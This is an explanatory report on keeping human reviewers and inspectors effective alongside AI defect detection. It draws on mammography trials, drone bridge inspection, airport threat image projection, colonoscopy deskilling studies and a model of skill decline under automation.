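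The software also tagged 59 per cent of the examinations in the AI group as normal before radiologists read them. Radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on these and 67 seconds on the others. They found 20 cancers among the 154,891 tagged examinations, or 1.3 per 10,000. In the group that radiologists read without AI support, the software classified 107,164 examinations as normal without showing them the result, and they found 25 cancers among those, or 2.3 per 10,000. The tag may have made radiologists less careful, but the numbers of cancers are small and the two groups of examinations may have differed.

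Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations that the AI tagged as normal. Reading work would have fallen by 57 per cent, and the detection rate would still have been about 17 per cent higher than without AI. The 20 cancers in those examinations, about 1 per cent of all the cancers found in the AI group, would have been missed. Flagged-only review involves the same trade-off, and whether it is acceptable depends on what happens to the cases nobody sees, since a woman may be screened again in two years but a cracked rail may fail sooner.

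Sweden's MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI. The AI decided whether one or two radiologists would read each examination and marked suspicious areas for them. Screening detected 80.5 per cent of cancers with AI and 73.8 per cent without it, and correctly cleared 98.5 per cent of healthy women in both groups (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, the arrangement reduced reading work by 44 per cent.

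The trial also counted cancers that doctors diagnosed between screenings, which include those that screening had missed. There were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other group. The difference could be due to chance, but the result makes a large increase in missed cancers unlikely. Few infrastructure owners have an equivalent count, because most do not follow up every place that an inspection passed as sound.

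MASAI is strong evidence that AI marks can help people overall, despite automation bias. It does not support removing human review of unflagged cases, because at least one radiologist still read every examination. Mammography is also an easier setting for AI than most inspections, because the images are standardised, the search is for one disease, and about six in 1,000 women in the German study had cancer, 60 times the prevalence in the million-image example.

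An AI that performs worse than people can still improve their results if it misses different cases. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* reports a simulation on past mammograms in which the AI alone detected a smaller share of cancers than a radiologist, by 2.6 percentage points. When the AI handled only the cases in which it was confident and left the rest to the radiologist, the combined share was 2.6 points higher than the radiologist's alone. An owner should therefore test the AI and the inspectors working together, even if the AI did worse than the inspectors in a direct comparison.

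### From finding defects to verifying them in Minnesota

The Robert Street Bridge in St Paul, Minnesota, is a concrete arch bridge from 1926, about 436 metres long. Collins Engineers, a consulting firm, inspected it for the state's transport department to prepare for a major repair. *Robert Street Bridge Rehabilitation* (Taurand, LoveLace and Becher, 2024) is the engineers' own account, written with the software company Bentley Systems. Drones photographed the bridge, and software turned the images into a 3D model. Engineers inspected the model in the office while AI marked cracks and broken concrete. They then took these findings to the bridge on tablets, verified them and added others.

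Barritt Lovelace, who led the work at Collins, told Crisan, a marketing manager at Bentley, that his team had moved from discovering many of the defects in the field to "just verifying that they're there". The team still relied on its inspectors' experience. In *An Icon Meets the Future*, Lovelace (2024) estimated that the model supplied 80 per cent of the information inspectors wanted before they reached the bridge, but wrote that nothing truly compares to an in-depth physical inspection.

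Taurand and colleagues report a 30 per cent saving in inspection hours, worth more than $90,000, but they don't report how many defects the AI missed or how many false alarms it raised. They describe AI defect detection as "still in early stages". The drone maker Skydio says the transport department estimates that staff detect 70 to 80 per cent of defects on digital models before field inspections. If that is right, people still have to find the other 20 to 30 per cent at the bridge. An engineer who arrives with a long list of cracks to verify could easily spend the visit checking those instead of looking for other defects.

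Taurand and colleagues also see the model as a quality check, because a second engineer can use it to review the field inspector's work without another visit. This review can catch a visible crack the inspector overlooked. But it is not an independent inspection, since the second engineer sees the same photographs and possibly the same AI marks. Separated layers inside the concrete may not show in either.

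The method still serves as a model for others. Minnesota's state bridge inspection engineer and Lovelace presented similar work in a webinar, ABC-UTC's *Minnesota DOT Innovates* (2026). An owner that adopts the method could have a separate team inspect one span without seeing the AI's findings, then compare the two lists. This would take a small part of the hours saved and show whether inspectors are checking the AI's findings instead of looking for defects themselves.

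### Testing the proposed remedies

**Judging before seeing the AI's answer** stops the AI from directing a person's first search. PRAIM's alerts worked this way and led to many additional diagnoses. But people can still abandon a correct judgment once they see the AI's answer. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* compared people's X-ray readings before and after they saw the AI's feedback. Accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points (9.6 among students) when it was wrong. An owner should save the person's first answer and require a second person to agree before anyone changes "defect" to "no defect".

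This remedy is difficult to combine with flagged-only review, because reviewers already know that the AI suspects something in every image they receive. Mixing the sample of unflagged images into the same queue, and hiding the AI's marks until the reviewer has answered, would make it harder to tell which images the AI flagged. In the million-image example, about half the queue would then be unflagged. A 1 per cent sample may be more useful for this purpose than for measuring the AI's miss rate.

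**Explanations** show the reviewer why the AI flagged an image, often with a heatmap that colours the areas that influenced its decision. Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, note that medical professionals are especially prone to follow wrong suggestions when they have little information to question them with. But accuracy in the X-ray study fell when the AI was wrong, even though its feedback included heatmaps. The study's before-and-after figures do not separate the effect of the heatmaps from that of the AI's verdict, so the heatmaps may have helped somewhat.

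In inspection, a heatmap could help reviewers find a small crack in a flagged image and catch some of the 9.5 defects they would otherwise dismiss, but it cannot help them catch the five defects in images that nobody opens.

**Authority to stop operation** helps only if someone recognises a problem. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study decided when to hand over the code, but they still handed it over with most of the hidden errors in it. The researchers conclude that leaving final approval to the user is not enough for meaningful human responsibility.

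Reviewers still need this authority for the defects they do recognise. At Audenshaw, the maintenance team had a month to deal with the clips the camera train had flagged. A reviewer who sees a displaced screw should be able to impose a speed limit or stop trains until an inspector has tested the fastenings by hand. If a survey produces nearly 10,000 false alarms, reviewers who mistake even 1 per cent of them for real defects would impose nearly 100 unnecessary restrictions, so the railway also needs enough inspectors to check each place quickly. Otherwise reviewers will come under pressure to let doubtful cases pass.

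## Keeping reviewers alert when defects are rare

Reviewers become more likely to miss defects as their attention falls during a long watch. Even well-rested people also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Shorter shifts may help with falling attention, but defects would still be just as rare.

### Long watches and rare targets

According to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, the psychologist Norman Mackworth began studying in 1943 why British airborne radar operators missed German submarines. In the experiments he published in 1948, people watched a clock hand, sometimes for more than two hours (*Revisiting the Concept of Vigilance*), and reported rare irregularities in its movement. They detected fewer as time passed. Bainbridge's half-hour limit on attention comes from this line of research.

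People also miss rare targets in photographs, even though these should be easier to review. An image stays on the screen until the reviewer moves on, while the clock hand's irregular movement is over in a moment, a difference that *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* emphasises. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated the problem in 2005 with simulated baggage screening. When they cut the share of images containing a target from 50 to 1 per cent, the share of targets missed rose from 7 to 30 per cent, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

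Experts at work show the same pattern. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. This raised the prevalence of cancer only from about 0.3 to 1 per cent. The radiologists missed 30 per cent of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in one session, where half the cases showed cancer, and missed 12 per cent. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed at work. Prevalence was not the only difference, since the second reading was obviously an experiment, but one would expect radiologists to try harder at work, where they believed the patients were real.

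Wolfe and colleagues also tested newly trained airport screeners on five sets of bags. Threats were common only in the fourth set, and Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* reports that the screeners detected them better in that set.

How rare each type of target is matters, as well as how common targets are overall. In a baggage-screening phone game, players found 92 per cent of the items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time (Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*). Players have less at stake than inspectors, but the gap is very large.

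### Why people miss what they rarely see

Signal detection theory separates a person's sensitivity from their decision threshold. Sensitivity is how well they can tell defects from sound surfaces, and the threshold is how much evidence they want before reporting a defect. Suppose a reviewer's impression of damage averages 0 for sound images and 2.5 for defective ones, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. The sensitivity, written d′, is then 2.5. The reviewer reports a defect whenever the impression exceeds the threshold.

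| Threshold | Defects reported | False alarms on sound images |
|---|---|---|
| 1.22 | 90% | 11% |
| 1.98 | 70% | 2.4% |
| 3.11 | 27% | 0.1% |

The reviewer is equally skilled in all three rows. If p is the prevalence, the threshold that gives the fewest errors in total is

d′/2 + ln[(1 − p)/p]/d′

The reporting threshold that makes a reviewer right most often is 1.25 when half the images show a defect and 3.11 when 1 in 106 does. At the lower prevalence, a reviewer using that threshold would report only 27 per cent of defects. This would be sensible if misses and false alarms were equally bad. If a miss is 100 times worse, the best threshold drops to about 1.27. Managers who complain about every unnecessary site visit are in effect asking reviewers to raise their threshold.

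*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed considerably stronger evidence before reporting one, but rarity had no consistent effect on their ability to tell targets from non-targets. The shift in threshold tended to be larger in smaller studies, which may mean that studies with weak results went unpublished, so the true shift could be smaller.

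People also stop searching sooner when targets are rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports eye-tracking research showing that they look at fewer objects in each image. This adds to the defects that reviewers look at but fail to report. A reviewer who looks at the right place in 80 per cent of defective images, and reports 90 per cent of the defects there, finds only 72 per cent of all defects.

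In simple laboratory searches, people sometimes miss a target because they press "nothing there" too quickly, and they would correct the mistake if they could. Review software should therefore have an undo button. But *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) explains that letting people correct their answers does not solve the problem in harder searches.

### What AI filtering changes

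In the million-image example, filtering raises the prevalence of defects from 1 in 10,000 images to 1 in 106 flagged images. Reviewers should therefore find a larger share of the defects they are shown than if they had to search every image.

However, 1 in 106 is still rare. At about that prevalence, the radiologists in Evans and colleagues' study missed 30 per cent of cancers. If reviewers missed 30 per cent of the flagged defects instead of the assumed 10 per cent, they would confirm 66.5 defects rather than 85.5. An uncommon type of defect remains extremely rare even after filtering. If only one of the 95 flagged defects is a displaced screw, a reviewer will see one in about 10,000 flagged images.

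Filtering makes defects even rarer in the other images, at about 1 in 198,000, so adding a 1 per cent sample of them to the reviewers' queue lowers defect prevalence there to about 1 in 210. An owner who does this has a stronger reason to add known defects too.

### Fake threats in airport X-rays

Airport screeners almost never see a real bomb, so airports keep them alert with threat image projection (TIP), which inserts recorded X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into the images of passengers' bags. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, describes a typical system that adds a fake threat to between 1 and 4 per cent of bags, in a random position. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether it was a fake. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the fake, in case the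 bag also contains a real threat. The screener's score is the share of fakes found. In the European Union, screeners who score too low must take extra training.

Buser and colleagues analysed 1.2 million of these fake threats, which 728 screeners saw at one European airport over four years. The screeners' scores on them predicted the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. TIP is therefore useful for comparing screeners, although an earlier study found a link between TIP scores and covert test results in one data set but not in another.

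The scores are less reliable as a measure of how many real threats screeners find. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger had 51 screeners judge 600 TIP images. About a third looked unrealistic, either because of how the system had placed the item or because the item was somewhere nobody would hide a weapon. The proportion was 65 per cent for items projected onto loose belongings in a tray and 8 per cent for items in bags. Unrealistic fakes are probably easier to find, so the scores are likely to be too high. Screeners could also learn to look for signs of editing instead of weapons.

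There is less evidence that fake threats improve detection of real ones. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which airports with threat image projection (TIP) detected more threats than those without it. In the paper's own experiments, students searched images for letters, and the researchers added images that always contained one. In one experiment, students' detection rate in the ordinary images rose from 70.5 to 78.9 per cent for the letter that appeared most often in the added images, with no increase in false alarms. In another, students got no better at finding a letter that never appeared in the added images. A railway that adds only images of missing clips should therefore not expect its reviewers to get better at noticing displaced screws.

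Chen and Howe had a more discouraging result. For the same total effort, they compared having two people read every image with having one person read each image plus extra images containing fake targets, which raised prevalence from 4 to 44 per cent. When the fake targets were realistic imitations of tumours, readers found more of the real ones, but their false alarm rate nearly tripled, to about 20 per cent. Their sensitivity, meaning their ability to tell targets from non-targets, did not improve. The experiment had only seven pairs of initial readers, most of them students, but Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial.

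A lower threshold can still be worthwhile when a miss is much worse than a false alarm. In the signal-detection example, moving from the 70 per cent row back to the 90 per cent row would find 19 more of the 95 flagged defects but add about 870 false alarms, or 46 for each extra defect. That might be acceptable if a second look at the image settles most of these alarms, but probably not if each one requires a site visit.

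### Seeding track and engine images

A seeded defect is a known defect that the owner places in the work to test whether a reviewer finds it. Realistic seeding is easier in remote review than at an airport checkpoint, where the screener can see the actual bag and the system has to edit a live image. A track reviewer has only the photograph, so the owner can use a complete, unedited image of a confirmed defect from another place. Its sleepers, fastenings, camera and season should match those of the surrounding images. Engine images are harder to match because a blade from a different engine may stand out by its colour or lighting, so it would be safer to insert a whole borescope video from an engine with known damage.

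Evans and colleagues disguised their test cases by giving each mammogram a fictitious name and number and a suitable medical history, and no radiologist reported recognising one as a test. A railway would similarly need to give each seeded image a plausible location and date. It should also insert some defect-free images in the same way, to measure false alarms and to avoid teaching reviewers that anything unfamiliar contains a defect. Seeded images should appear at irregular times, and the owner should keep adding new ones. The airport that Buser and colleagues studied replaced at least 10 per cent of its TIP images every year.

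Seeds should enter the queue after the AI has filtered the images, with the same marks the AI would have added. Some should have the mark in the wrong place or no mark, to test whether automation bias leads reviewers to overlook defects the AI missed.

**Every seeded defect must stay out of the maintenance record.** A forgotten seed could close a line or ground an aircraft, and would later look like a repair that nobody had carried out. As soon as a radiologist tried to file an abnormal report on a test case, Evans and colleagues told them it was a test and blocked the case from official interpretation. An inspection system should likewise tell the reviewer that the defect was seeded and intercept the report before it creates a work order. If no such message appears, the reviewer must treat the defect as real. At the end of each shift, someone other than the reviewer should check that the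 number of seeds removed equals the number inserted, and that no real defect was removed with them. The owner must also exclude seeds from defect statistics and from the images used to retrain the AI.

If the owner instead adds a defect to a real image, the reviewer must see the original afterwards, as airport screeners do. Otherwise a real crack in the same image could go unexamined.

### Breaks, feedback, second readers and bursts

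The evidence for **shorter shifts** is weaker than their use in airports suggests. The European Union limits X-ray screening to 20 minutes at a time and the United States to 30, although Speed, Silva and colleagues (2015) could not find the origin of the American limit. In a laboratory test described in Buser's *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (2023), screeners worked for an hour, either continuously or with a ten-minute break every 20 minutes, and the breaks had no effect on performance. In a four-month field study of sessions up to an hour long, detection fell over time only when screeners had many images to analyse per minute. Buser suggests that airports could consider sessions of 30 to 40 minutes, but individuals differed a lot. An owner can check its reviewers by comparing how many seeds they find early and late in a session.

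**Rotation** usually accompanies these limits. Screeners at the airport in Buser and colleagues' study moved between four positions about every 20 minutes. This both changed their task and limited their screening time, so the airport's record does not show what rotation adds. Track reviewers could alternate between reviewing photographs and checking defects in the field, which would also give them some practice without the AI.

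**Feedback** after every image can make matters worse. Caruso and colleagues found larger threshold shifts in studies that gave it, probably because nearly every message confirms that there was nothing to find. Becker and colleagues gave feedback only on the extra images, all of which contained a target, and it improved detection. By the same logic, reviewers should hear promptly about confirmed defects and about seeds they missed. A monthly list of only their false alarms would make them less willing to report defects. Some experiments have improved detection by falsely telling people that they had missed targets, but an owner who did this would soon lose the reviewers' trust.

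Second readers help most with defects that are easy to see. *Errors in visual search* found that people miss clearly visible targets almost at random, so another person has a good chance of catching them. It also found that people tend to miss the same hard-to-see targets repeatedly. This may partly explain why studies disagree on whether double reading counters the effect of low prevalence. Cymek's letter-search experiment does not settle the question because it did not vary how rare the letters were.

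*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one of seven remedies in a 2007 study by Wolfe and colleagues, **bursts of higher prevalence**, improved the detection of rare targets. The researchers inserted ten blocks of 40 images among 1,000 ordinary ones. Half the images in each block contained a target, and people received feedback on their answers in these blocks. False alarms also rose. The airport screeners' improvement carried over into their fifth set of bags, but Chen and Howe report that the effect generally wears off within a few dozen images, or about five minutes at eight seconds per image. A burst might suit the start of a short session on a critical bridge, but repeating bursts all day would take up too much of reviewers' time.

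Becker and colleagues list several other ideas that have failed: forcing people to wait before answering, showing them which parts of the image they have not looked at, and showing each half of the image separately.

### How many seeds each reviewer needs

Suppose a reviewer normally finds 90 per cent of seeded defects and the owner wants to notice within a month if this falls to 70 per cent. The owner should set the number of misses that triggers a warning high enough that a reviewer who still finds 90 per cent has at most a 5 per cent chance of reaching it. The owner can calculate this number from the binomial distribution, assuming that the reviewer finds or misses each seed independently.

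| Seeds per month | Warning if the reviewer misses | Chance of a warning at 90% detection | Chance of a warning at 70% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 or more | 1.3% | 35% |
| 20 | 5 or more | 4.3% | 76% |
| 25 | 6 or more | 3.3% | 81% |
| 33 | 7 or more | 4.2% | 91% |
| 50 | 10 or more | 2.5% | 96% |

Ten seeds a month would usually be too few to detect the fall, while 33 would be enough nine times out of ten. If two reviewers share the 10,094 flagged images, they need 66 seeds between them, which take about nine minutes a month to review. Finding enough defects is harder. With a library of about 200, a reviewer would go six months before seeing the same one again. The owner should draw each month's seeds at random, so that a difficult batch does not look like a loss of attention. If reviewers find nearly all the seeds, the set is too easy to give much warning.

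Keeping reviewers alert may take more seeds than measuring their performance does. The 66 seeds raise the prevalence of defects in the queue from 1 in 106 to about 1 in 63. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, 2.9 per cent of bags had fake threats. Matching that rate would take about 300 seeds, or 40 minutes of reviewing. Some of these could be repeats that do not count towards the score.

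Thirty-three seeds are also too few to assess performance on a single type of defect, so the owner should do that by combining results from all reviewers over several months. They are also too few to rank reviewers fairly. Buser and colleagues needed about 100 fake threats per screener for a reliability of 0.7, which means that 70 per cent of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people. They cite advice to aim for at least 0.8 before a score has consequences for an individual. By the formula they use, reaching 0.8 would take about 170 seeds, or five months at 33 a month.

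A first warning should therefore lead to a retest. With 20 reviewers who all still find 90 per cent of defects, the plan would produce about ten false warnings a year, but the chance of a given reviewer getting one in each of two consecutive months is only about 1 in 600. Without waiting for the retest, someone else should recheck the flagged images that the reviewer dismissed that month. There would be about 5,000, and rechecking them would take 11 hours. If the reviewer's detection rate has fallen to 70 per cent, about 14 of those images contain real defects.

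## Keeping inspectors skilled when machines do the routine work

Inspectors still need to find defects without AI when the camera train is out of service, when the software does not cover a type of track, and when they have to judge whether an alert is right. Experienced inspectors can lose this skill if they stop using it, which is called deskilling. New inspectors may not acquire it at all, because a machine now does the work that taught their predecessors.

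Suppose a railway has 20 inspectors who each find 70 per cent of defects unaided. Two retire each year, and their replacements, who learned mainly by reviewing AI alerts, find 50 per cent. After five years the average is 60 per cent, although nobody has lost any skill. If the owner compared inspectors only with their own earlier scores, it would miss this decline, so it should also compare new inspectors with the people they replaced.

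### Doctors who worked with and without AI

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera and AI can mark suspected growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI in late 2021. The clinics used AI only on certain dates, so doctors still did some examinations without it. The study compared unaided examinations from the three months before AI was introduced with those from the three months after, excluding each clinic's first 100 examinations after the introduction.

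The main measure was the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. It fell from 28.4 per cent (226 of 795) to 22.4 per cent (145 of 648), and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience.

This measure is not a probability of detection (POD), because nobody knew how many patients had adenomas. The rate would have fallen if fewer patients had them in the second period, even with doctors searching equally well. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31 per cent lower. But the number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly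 changed.

The doctors' workload is a more serious problem for the study. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that tiredness or lack of time could explain the fall. He also doubted that such experienced doctors would lose real skill within three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues could not check whether the doctors had hurried, because they had no data on search times.

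Doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations with AI, also below the 28.4 per cent before its introduction, though that difference could be due to chance. A heavier workload could lower both rates. In a reply to letters about the study, three of its authors called the work "hypothesis-generating" and asked for trials to establish whether the effect is real.

Later studies have not confirmed it. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so their rates cannot be compared directly with the Polish ones.

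| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

In Norway, neither group's unaided rate changed significantly. For experienced doctors, the result does not rule out a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent, which would be a meaningful loss. All seven inexperienced doctors gained experience during the study, which could have hidden some deskilling, and three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

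The two studies also measured unaided work at different times. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may disappear once the AI is gone. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura and colleagues, 2025), a three-year study at one Japanese centre, found no decline in unaided detection even though AI remained in half the examination rooms. But the doctors may have improved with experience over the three years, and the study did not assign them to AI at random.

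An owner should therefore treat deskilling among experienced inspectors as a plausible risk of unknown size. Testing inspectors on their first shift without AI, and again a week or two later, can partly distinguish lost skill from changed habits. If their performance recovered quickly, that would suggest it had declined mostly because they were searching less carefully.

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the study, argue that practising one task less is not harmful in itself, because doctors can turn their attention to other tasks. They consider it unsafe when the hospital does not preserve the skills it would need if the AI were absent or wrong. They recommend measuring performance separately with and without AI and scheduling regular work with the AI off.

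### Which skills pilots keep

Airline pilots have worked with automation for much longer than doctors have. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator with different combinations of automated systems switched off. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours.

The 16 pilots' hand-eye skills were mostly intact. With the autopilot off, and without the display that tells pilots which control movements to make, they left their course on only one of 48 arrival tasks. Only two said they ever practised flying this way.

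The pilots had more trouble keeping track of the flight and working out what had gone wrong. In one test, they navigated by radio beacons instead of the flight computer. Fifteen of the 16 reached the beacon, but seven missed the point at which a pilot must abandon a landing if the runway is not in sight. Six then failed to fly the published heading. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant navigation error.

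The researchers also disabled the warnings and made instruments fail. When the altimeter lagged, all 16 pilots said something was wrong, but only 11 checked it against the other altimeters, and 12 strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. Pilots who said they practised such failures in their regular training did no better, perhaps because the training covered only a few familiar ones.

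Casner and colleagues had no earlier scores for these pilots, so their experiment shows which skills were weak but not how far they had declined. A 1971 experiment they cite did measure forgetting. After four months without flying, pilots retained their hand-eye skills well but had become significantly worse at recalling procedures, tracking their position and recognising abnormal situations.

If inspection skills follow a similar pattern, an inspector will probably remember how to use a wrench or a crack gauge. The greater risk is that they forget where a structure tends to fail, or don't follow up an odd sign. At Audenshaw, for example, a supervisor needed to know that screws had broken there before. A practice programme that only rehearses the use of tools would not address this risk.

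### What is known about inspectors

Research on track inspectors shows why skill might suffer but does not measure the loss. *Reducing Hazards Associated with Visual and Automation-Aided Track Inspections* (France, Melnik and colleagues, 2021), written for the US rail regulator, analyses how inspection could go wrong with and without automated geometry measurement. The team visited three passenger railroads and based its analysis on interviews, expert advice and earlier research. Its recommendations stress the value of hands-on training.

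The US trials that cut visual inspection to once a week reduced inspectors' opportunity to practise. Reason Foundation's *Expanding automated track inspection can improve rail safety*, which argues for more automation, cites an analysis in which the time inspectors occupied the track fell by about a quarter. That figure doesn't measure how many defects the inspectors could still find.

The argument that AI erodes inspectors' skills therefore rests mainly on comparisons with doctors and pilots. An owner could collect better evidence during its own rollout by testing every inspector unaided beforehand, introducing the AI to depots in random order, and retesting inspectors the same way at all depots every few months. A heavier workload or a hard winter would affect depots with and without the AI alike, so the owner would be less likely to mistake the effects of either for deskilling.

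### Why a better machine can leave weaker inspectors

Owners may let skill decline even when they know the risk. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, explain this with a mathematical model of an organisation whose staff and an automated checker both look for errors. It starts from d′, the measure of how well someone can tell defects from sound items. In the model, independent sources of evidence add up in its square:

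d′<sup>2</sup> = basic evidence + human skill + automated checker

Basic evidence, meaning what an untrained person could see, is set at 0.25. At a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, the chance of detecting an error is Φ(d′ − 1.645), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The next table applies these formulas to an increase in human skill from 2 to 3.

| Checker | Detection at skill 2 | Detection at skill 3 | Gain in percentage points |
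|---|---|---|---|
| None (0) | 44.2% | 56.3% | 12.0 |
| Weak (2.25) | 68.3% | 75.8% | 7.5 |
| Strong (16) | 99.6% | 99.7% | 0.1 |

Extra skill is worth a lot when there is no checker but almost nothing when a strong one is working. The organisation loses 15 per cent of its skill each period unless it pays for practice and training to replace it, and it weighs that cost against the harm from errors it expects to miss. Because the checker works 80 per cent of the time, making it stronger reduces the benefit of each hour of practice, and the organisation lets its skill decline until the remaining practice is worth the cost. When the checker fails, the organisation has only the basic evidence and its remaining human skill to rely on.

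Gan and Gan simulated three organisations that differ only in the quality of their checker. In each, the checker works for a long period and then goes down.

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Detection while it works | At the start of an outage | After 10 periods of outage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
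| Most informative | none | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

The model's parameters are invented, so its detection rates do not describe any real inspectorate. The simulated organisation foresees the loss of skill and bears all the harm from missed errors, so the pattern does not depend on careless managers. Over the long run, the organisation is right to prefer the best checker, with which it misses 8.8 per cent of errors on average, compared with 15.0 per cent with the weakest. During outages, however, it misses 41.3 per cent if it has been using the best checker and 23.0 per cent if it has been using the weakest.

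An owner that cannot accept such results during an outage has to set a minimum level of unaided detection, because minimising average cost will not ensure one. In the simulation, guaranteeing at least 50 per cent detection during any outage raises costs by about 15 per cent for the organisation with the best checker. The other two organisations already meet that level.

### How well the model fits inspection

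Some of the model's assumptions suit inspection better than others. Its main result holds at any checker quality if the false-alarm rate is above about 2.3 per cent. At lower rates, it still holds if the checker and the basic evidence alone would detect at least half of the errors. The AI in the million-image example raises false alarms on 1 per cent of sound images, but it meets this second condition because it finds 95 per cent of the defects.

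The assumption that human and machine evidence is independent is weaker. If a reviewer and the AI judge the same blurred photograph, their evidence overlaps and the true d′ is lower than the value calculated from the sum. Human skill can also make the AI more useful, as when an experienced inspector recognises which alerts matter. An owner can test for this by comparing how much the AI improves its best and worst inspectors' scores. If the best inspectors gain more in d′<sup>2</sup>, a better AI may not reduce the value of their skill.

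The model also assumes that the organisation knows when its checker has failed. When a camera system fails without raising an alert, nobody calls on the inspectors, so their skill doesn't help until someone notices the failure.

Perhaps the largest uncertainty is how quickly inspectors lose skill. Gan and Gan use a loss of 15 per cent per period as an illustration, but they do not define the length of a period. If inspectors lose very little skill in a year, or if a modest training programme makes up for the loss, a better machine need not leave them less skilled.

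### Why retraining can come too late

Gan and Gan also calculate how much skill an organisation needs at the start of an outage if new training takes time to work. In this separate example, skill falls by 10 per cent each period, and training that begins with the outage takes effect four periods later. The organisation needs a skill level of at least 1 throughout.

| Periods since the outage began | Skill if it starts at 1 | Skill if it starts at 1.372 |
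|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.372 |
| 1 | 0.900 | 1.235 |
| 2 | 0.810 | 1.111 |
| 3 | 0.729 | 1.000 |

The first new training counts in period 4, so the starting level has to cover four rounds of inspection but only three losses. It is therefore 1/0.9<sup>3</sup>, or 1.372. With a delay of L periods and a share q of skill surviving each one, the general formula is

starting skill = required skill / q<sup>L−1</sup>

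Suppose the owner needs inspectors to find 70 per cent of defects throughout the outage, with the same false-alarm rate and basic evidence as before. That takes a skill of 4.46. Multiplying by 1.372 gives the skill they need at the start, 6.11, which corresponds to finding 81 per cent of defects. Inspectors who only just meet the standard on the day the AI fails will fall below it before any retraining helps.

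The reserve can be smaller if inspectors recover their skill by working without the AI during the outage, or if current trainees qualify before it ends. Sometimes the owner can also reduce the need for inspection. For example, a railway that can slow its trains until the camera train returns needs fewer skilled inspectors than one that must keep running at full speed.

Accepting more false alarms also helps. In the simulation with the best checker, raising the false-alarm rate from 5 to 20 per cent lifts detection at the start of an outage from 21.5 to 50.6 per cent. Inspectors could do the same by reporting anything doubtful, if enough staff are available to check their reports.

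### Practice rules for reactor operators and pilots

Nuclear power and aviation already require people to practise. Gan and Gan summarise the US rules for reactor operators. To keep an active licence, an operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five 12-hour shifts in the role every quarter. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning. Operators also take a practical skills test every year and practise responding to specified abnormal events, on a simulator where necessary.

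The rule for airline pilots is narrower. To serve on a type of aircraft, a pilot must have made at least three take-offs and landings in it during the previous 90 days. This ensures recent practice in two critical tasks, but it is weak evidence that the pilot can diagnose a faulty altimeter. The reactor rules are the better model for inspection because they combine regular work with a test and rehearsal of rare events.

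Recent practice seems to matter more than long service. Gan and Gan cite a study of 126 airline pilots in which recent flying predicted performance on a manual landing approach better than total flying experience did. This is a reason to apply the same practice minimum to veteran inspectors, although the study was observational.

Encouraging practice is less useful if nobody records it. In 2013, the US aviation regulator urged airlines to have pilots fly manually more often. Three years later, government auditors found that the regulator was poorly placed to determine how often pilots did so.

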